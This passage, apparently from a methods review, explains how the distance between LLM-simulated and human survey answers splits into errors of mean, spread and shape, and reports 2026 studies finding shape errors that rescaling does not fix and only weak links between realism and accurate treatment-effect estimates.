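The three parts measure errors in the average, the spread and the shape, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two distributions' quantiles. For the model that uses four ratings, the first two parts are zero, so the whole squared distance, 1.27, comes from shape.

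*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) used this split on simulated survey answers and found errors of shape that low variance could not explain. One test used skewness, a measure of how lopsided the answers are. To isolate the effect of changing the average and spread, the researchers shifted and squeezed the human answers to match the model's average and spread. In the largest of three datasets, with 496 outcomes, the skewness of these adjusted answers had a correlation of 0.63 with that of the original human answers, while the correlation for the model's own answers was −0.03. Stretching the model's answers to the right variance would therefore not have corrected their shape.

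Even a simulation that matches the whole distribution well may not serve its purpose. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared three models with an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. How closely the simulated answers resembled the real ones was only weakly related to how accurately the models estimated treatment effects. Choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers sometimes made those estimates worse.
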